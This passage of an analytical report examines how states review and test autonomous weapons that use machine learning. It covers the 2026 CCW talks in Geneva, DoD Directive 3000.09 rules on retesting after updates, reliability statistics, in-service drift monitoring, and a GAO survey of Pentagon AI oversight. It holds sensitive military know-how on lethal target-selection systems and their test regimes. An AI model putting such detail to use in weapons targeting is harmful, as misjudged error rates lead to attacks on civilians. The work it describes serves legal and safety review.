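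The argument for banning unpredictable weapons is based on the commander's duties. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will attack can't judge whether the civilian harm will be excessive or decide which precautions to take. Restrictions based on test results help only while conditions resemble those in the tests, and the enemy has a strong incentive to change those conditions.

Defenders of the existing law can reply that no weapon is entirely predictable, and that the word "sufficiently" leaves open how predictable a weapon must be. Nobody knows which vessel the launcher aircraft will wrongly attack, but testers can predict roughly how many it will wrongly attack under stated conditions. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the ICRC's rule would ban it, and they would have to argue about the same error rates that a weapons reviewer already examines. The objection is strong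 for this aircraft at sea, but weaker for a policy that no one has tested against an adaptive opponent, because then there is no reliable error rate to argue about.

Others would keep national reviews but change how states carry them out. Wolf and colleagues write that the themes of the Sydney meeting included a multi-disciplinary approach, the role of industry, and legal review as a process compared with legal review as an outcome. In a program announcement for a March 2026 event, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, described procurement as the phase in which officials specify how people will interact with the weapon, lawyers conduct reviews, and engineers gather evidence that the weapon works as intended.

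Involving lawyers early matters more for a learned weapon because the important choices come early. If a lawyer asks on the first day whether the training images include hospital ships, the developers can easily collect some. If the question comes a month before fielding, they may have to retrain the model and repeat the tests. Engineers can also explain what a figure such as 0.1% leaves out, which few lawyers are trained to see for themselves. A review that ends at fielding would be out of date after the next software release, but if review continued, reviewers would need a rule for which changes matter.

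Continuous review has drawbacks. A lawyer who has spent three years advising the developers may find it hard to tell them that the weapon is unlawful. One solution is for a second lawyer, who took no part in the project, to sign the final opinion. Small states may not have enough specialists for even one continuous review. A better process also wouldn't supply the missing standard for how many wrong attacks the law permits, which engineers can't determine by calculating an error rate.

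The three positions conflict less than they appear to. Even if states banned unpredictable weapons, they would still need reviewers to decide which weapons those were, and the reviewers would need engineers and good test data to do so. The real disagreement is over whether states should be free to set the threshold themselves.

### The 2026 talks in Geneva

States have discussed these questions since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In 2023 they gave a group of experts three years to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

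The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), would have prohibited the use of such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This resembles the ICRC's proposal but ties the test to the circumstances of use, so the launcher aircraft could pass the test at sea and fail it in the town. Under the draft, states should also conduct legal reviews, review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon selects targets, and test the weapon with realistic simulations. People would have to prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning.

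The draft introduced the measures on reviews and testing with "should" and described them as additional to states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, objected in March that reviews are already a duty under Article 36. It wanted states to delete the phrase about additional obligations and make the whole list binding. A recommendation to conduct reviews adds little for parties to the protocol, but even a recommendation would be new for states outside it, such as India and Israel.

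The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group, told the preparatory meeting that the agreed elements included human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was similarly critical but considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

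Under the report's definition, states might have to review sensors and software that are not weapons. The definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the new wording could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and a third unit fires. The units that work together may change from one attack to the next, so a review might have to cover sensors and software because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. Sari doubts that this was clearly intended.

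The wider definition helps reviewers because target-recognition software might run on a server far from the missile. A review limited to the missile would then miss the part most likely to cause an unlawful attack, for example by mistaking a lorry for a launcher. But the wider definition also means more work, since a network of 20 sensors and ten launchers has 200 possible sensor-launcher pairs, even before anyone updates the software.

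The CCW review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

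The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Armed forces will probably field many weapons that learn to select and engage targets during those two years. Their lawyers will have to judge those weapons under existing law and decide for themselves how many errors are acceptable.

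## Retesting after changes and monitoring in service

Lawyers, testers and senior officials approve a particular version of a weapon, but the developers of a weapon that uses machine learning may replace that version within weeks. They might have new images of tanks in snow to train it on, or need to counter a new enemy tactic. Testers then have to work out how much of the old evidence still applies. They also need a way to detect when an unchanged weapon is becoming less reliable because its surroundings have changed.

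### Operating states and the state transition matrix

Section 3 of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers changes made after a weapon's initial operational test. Testers must check that each change hasn't degraded critical safety features, and must identify any new "operating states". DOT&E can direct them to study how the weapon behaves in each new or revised state, and a change to the "state transition matrix" may require another operational test of the whole weapon.

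An operating state is a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system, and the matrix describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. A drone with hand-written control software might have four states:

| From | To transit | To search | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | Yes | – | Yes |
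| Return | No | No | No | – |

If engineers decide that the drone should attack any tank it passes on the way home, one "No" in the bottom row becomes "Yes". A tester can then see that the drone may now attack outside its search area, when it is low on fuel and perhaps above friendly troops, and can plan tests for those conditions. If the engineers add a fifth state, in which the drone circles while waiting for an operator's approval, the tester has eight more possible transitions to examine.

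The matrix doesn't capture every change, even in ordinary software. An engineer could lower the score at which the drone moves from search to attack, say from 0.95 to 0.90, without altering the matrix. But the tester can find the changed line of code, see which transition it affects and treat the attack state as revised.

Suppose the developers retrain the drone's recogniser. The drone still moves from search to attack when it recognises a tank, so the matrix stays the same. But retraining can adjust all the network's weights at once, so its response to any image may have changed. Say the old recogniser mistook 100 of 10,000 harmless objects for tanks and the new one mistakes 80. If only 30 objects fool both, the developers have corrected 70 mistakes and introduced 50 new ones. Although the total has fallen, the drone will now attack 50 objects it used to leave alone. Department of Defense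 Manual 5000.101 warns that repeated training on the same inputs may produce different models, so new mistakes can appear even without new data.

The directive's loose definition also allows a reading in which each new set of weights creates new operating states, so every update could lead to a full retest. Under the narrower reading, a retrained network might not count as a new state. A program office can avoid this argument by listing "does not attack buses" among the weapon's critical safety features, a term the directive does not define. Testers must check those features after every change, whether or not the matrix changes.

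### Fast updates and full retests

The directive also requires that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. Developers can meet this requirement and still test every change only if the tests are fast too. A company that can retrain a policy in a week still can't correct the behaviour quickly if the tests take three months.

The drone that hunts tanks needs 299 missions without a failure to show 99% reliability at 95% confidence. If its developers release a new version every month and testers restart the count each time, testing will require 3,588 missions a year. At ten missions a day, testing one version takes 30 days, so testers would finish about when the next version arrived.

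They would also reject many good updates. Even if each version failed only once in 1,000 missions, about three of the twelve would not pass. Bad versions would get more chances to pass, too. If all twelve were just below the required standard, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed.

The army could instead fly 25 missions a month, or 300 a year. If none failed, testers would have good evidence that the *average* failure rate of the twelve versions was no more than about 1%. But the version now in use would have flown only 25 of those missions, and 25 missions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%.

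### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Testers can reduce the number of live missions if they have a good reason to apply earlier results to the new version.

An automated regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a computer runs on every release to find anything that has stopped working. The manual tells test organisations to automate these tests as much as possible. With ordinary software, engineers can often trace which parts of a program a change affects and run only the relevant tests. After retraining a network, they should run the whole suite, which is practical if the tests are simulated.

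A test suite is good at catching known faults that return. It catches new faults only if they appear in situations someone thought to include. That becomes less likely if developers train the system on the suite's scenarios, so testers should withhold some variations from the developers.

**Comparing the old and new policies** on the same scenarios makes better use of earlier live flights. The manual mentions a related method, differential testing, which treats disagreement between similar programs as a sign of a fault. Suppose 299 clean live missions have shown that the old policy fails at most 1% of the time. Testers run both policies through the same 10,000 simulated missions, and the new one fails in 20 that the old one completed. At 95% confidence, such cases make up at most about 0.3% of missions. The new policy can fail only where the old one also fails or in one of these new cases,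 so its failure rate is at most

1% + 0.3% = 1.3%

The combined confidence is at least 90%, since either limit could be wrong. The result is slightly above the maximum the officials allow, so the testers would need either more live flights or an old policy that had passed with some margin. They would also have 20 failures to study.

This calculation assumes that the simulator accurately estimates the difference between the two policies' failure rates, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. For example, if the simulated drag is too low, it may affect both policies in much the same way. The assumption fails if retraining has taught the new policy to exploit a simulator error that the old policy did not exploit.

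Testers can compare the old and new versions of a recogniser without a simulator by running both on images that drones have recorded in the field. They can also load the new version onto drones in service and record its outputs while the drones still act on the old version's. This works less well for a manoeuvring policy, because the old policy's actions determine which situations the drone encounters.

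Officials could also approve some changes in advance, such as retraining the recogniser on new images of the same vehicles, as long as the architecture stays the same and each version passes set tests. This saves time, but even a limited change to a network's data or software can cause a large change in its behaviour. The limits should therefore apply mainly to measured behaviour, such as how many harmless objects the new version attacks that the old one did not.

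Small permitted changes can also add up. If each update is allowed to raise the rate of wrong attacks by a tenth, twelve updates could roughly triple it. Testers should compare every version with the one officials originally approved as well as with the version just before it.

A program could combine these methods, for example by flying the full 299 missions once a year and 30 for each of the other eleven releases, mostly in scenarios where the old and new versions behave differently. That would take 629 live missions instead of 3,588. Before accepting this reduction, officials should know that the evidence for the eleven intermediate versions would depend heavily on the simulator.

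### Monitoring a weapon in service

A weapon can also get worse without an update. Before a weapon is fielded, the directive requires a monitoring regime that can identify changes in the environment, the data the weapon receives and the way troops use it. Changes in use are easy to overlook because they may leave no trace in the software. For example, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, according to Tan, but an operator still had to approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If a unit dropped that step, the drones could attack without human approval even though their software had not changed.

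*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a wider rule that took effect on 8 September. Military organisations must set risk requirements for each AI capability, check its performance before deployment and monitor it continuously in operation. A human must also approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. That person can read the changed lines of ordinary code, but would have to rely on test results for a retrained network.

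Manual 5000.101 adds detail for the systems it covers, which do not include reinforcement-learned policies. Programs must decide in advance what will trigger new tests, and test organisations must support timely detection of data drift, which is a difference between the weapon's current inputs and those its developers and testers used. One simple method is to monitor the recogniser's scores. Suppose 4% of objects in the operational test received an uncertain score, between 0.4 and 0.6. If 7% of the last 1,000 objects in the field did, chance is an unlikely explanation, and somebody should check the images for causes such as snow or a dirty camera lens.

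Someone has to choose how large a change in a drone's scores will raise an alarm. If each drone checked its scores daily and had a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm each time, a fleet of 1,000 would produce about 50 false alarms a day, and crews would soon ignore the alarms.

Drift detection can also miss the most dangerous errors. A recogniser that gives a bus a score of 0.97 does not look uncertain. An enemy who builds convincing decoys is trying to produce exactly the inputs that the drone expects. Programs therefore need several triggers, for example:

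| Event | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Many unfamiliar inputs in one area | Stop autonomous attacks there and test the recogniser on the recorded images |
| New camera or processor | Run the regression suite again and fly the old and new configurations in the same conditions |
| New enemy tactic | Repeat the operational trials with an opposing force that uses it |
| Confirmed attack on a wrong target | Suspend autonomous attacks by every drone with that version and reconstruct the engagement |

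The last response covers the whole version because every copy has the same weights.

The manual also calls for automated ways to alert people or disengage the system, and for the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version works well when an update has introduced a fault. It is less useful if the developers issued the update because an enemy had learned to beat the old version. The old version also may not work with a new camera. In those cases the army needs a safer mode that it has already tested, such as requiring an operator to approve each attack.

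### Why combat gives poor data on errors

The army cannot rely on combat to reveal the errors left in an update it releases quickly. An attack drone usually destroys itself along with its recordings, and jamming may stop it from sending them first. The target often lies in enemy territory, where the army cannot inspect the wreck. The enemy may hide its losses or claim that a military vehicle was civilian.

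Missed targets are even harder to count. If a drone fails to detect a camouflaged tank, its log records no target, and an analyst reviewing the same images may miss the tank too.

Suppose ten of a force's 1,000 attacks hit the wrong object, but investigators can establish what the drone hit in only 200 cases, and find two errors. If the force divides two by 1,000, it will report an error rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. Dividing by the 200 checked attacks gives 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Even this assumes that the checked attacks resemble the others, which they may not, because investigators can most easily reach places that friendly troops have captured.

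Poor data can also make the next version worse. If developers label an image "tank" because the drone attacked it and nobody reported an error, they will train the new recogniser to repeat the old one's mistakes.

The army can improve the data by having drones transmit their last images before impact, sending a second drone to watch some attacks, and choosing at random which attacks to investigate. These measures require money and bandwidth, and commanders will often have more urgent uses for the second drone.

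### When an update needs new approval

A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures it is expected to face have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Officials then have to approve it twice, as they would a new weapon.

A drone approved to attack tanks in the desert would fairly clearly need a new review before the army modified it to attack artillery in towns. Retraining the recogniser on more pictures of the same tanks is harder to classify, because the directive does not define "substantially" or "algorithm". The manual's glossary describes an algorithm as a process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining produces a new model but does not change the algorithm. However, the directive refers to reprogramming "autonomy algorithms" on new data,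 which suggests that retraining does change them.

If every monthly update counted as substantial, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to conduct 24 reviews a year for one drone. They would have little time to examine any properly, so program offices will have good reason to interpret "substantial" narrowly. The officials could prevent much of the argument over what counts by stating the scope of their approval in measurable terms, including the highest acceptable rate of wrong attacks in each environment.

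The rule also gives a program manager who wants to avoid review by senior officials a reason to leave a weakness in place. It applies to modified weapons, so an enemy's new decoys do not by themselves require a senior review of an unchanged drone, but an update designed to resist the decoys might. The duty to monitor should still lead to more testing of the unchanged drone.

Legal review has a lower threshold on paper. The directive requires a review for any "modification", without saying it must be substantial, so read literally, it covers every retrained version. Lawyers could make this manageable by tying their approval to test results. In the example of the aircraft that hunts missile launchers at sea, the reviewer accepted that about 1% of its reports would be wrong. If a new version mistook 0.3% of harmless vessels for launchers instead of 0.1%, about 3% of its reports would be wrong,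 and the lawyers should review it again. If the new version stayed within the approved error rates in all tested conditions, a short written confirmation might be enough.

### GAO's survey and the case for speed

Rules on monitoring help only if programs carry them out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined the Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, and the projects included automatic target recognition.

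Three of the ten officials did not know whether their system would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets. The office that helps staff apply these tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

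EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the other seven officials said their systems would be monitored. GAO cautioned that this small sample cannot show how common the problems are among the department's AI projects, of which officials had counted 378. Some of the ten were at an early stage, so an official might reasonably not have known how the finished system would be monitored. But developers need to decide early what a drone will record and transmit, because adding this later may be difficult.

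The survey does not show that any program broke Directive 3000.09. The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum, and the director of GAO's review told NPR that it is guidance the department wants people to follow, "not a department instruction". The directive requires monitoring for weapons, but NPR does not identify the three projects, and they may not be weapons.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026, so it also can't show the effects of that strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department wants to collect feedback from troops within days and deliver updates faster than an enemy can adapt. It also wants the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public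 release, though that target doesn't directly apply to a policy that a weapons company trains for its own drone.

Under the memorandum, officials must "eliminate blockers" in areas that include "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean faster tests, and one of the strategy's seven lead projects is supposed to speed up AI-enabled simulation. It could also mean fewer tests, because a new board can waive requirements that are not in statute. The memorandum doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive's retesting rules are department policy, not statute, so the board can apparently waive them.

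The argument for fast updates is strong when an enemy has learned to beat a weapon. If a new tactic cuts a drone company's success rate from 90% to 30%, about 60 more enemy columns get through for every 100 missions flown before the update. Soldiers may die as a result, and a cautious tester should count those deaths too.

If an updated drone is bad at stopping columns, the army will soon notice enemy tanks crossing the bridge and can go back to the old version. But the army may not find out for months that the new version attacks more buses, and it cannot undo those attacks. Testers who have only a week to check an urgent update should therefore spend most of that week looking for new wrong attacks, and accept more uncertainty about how many tanks the drone will destroy.
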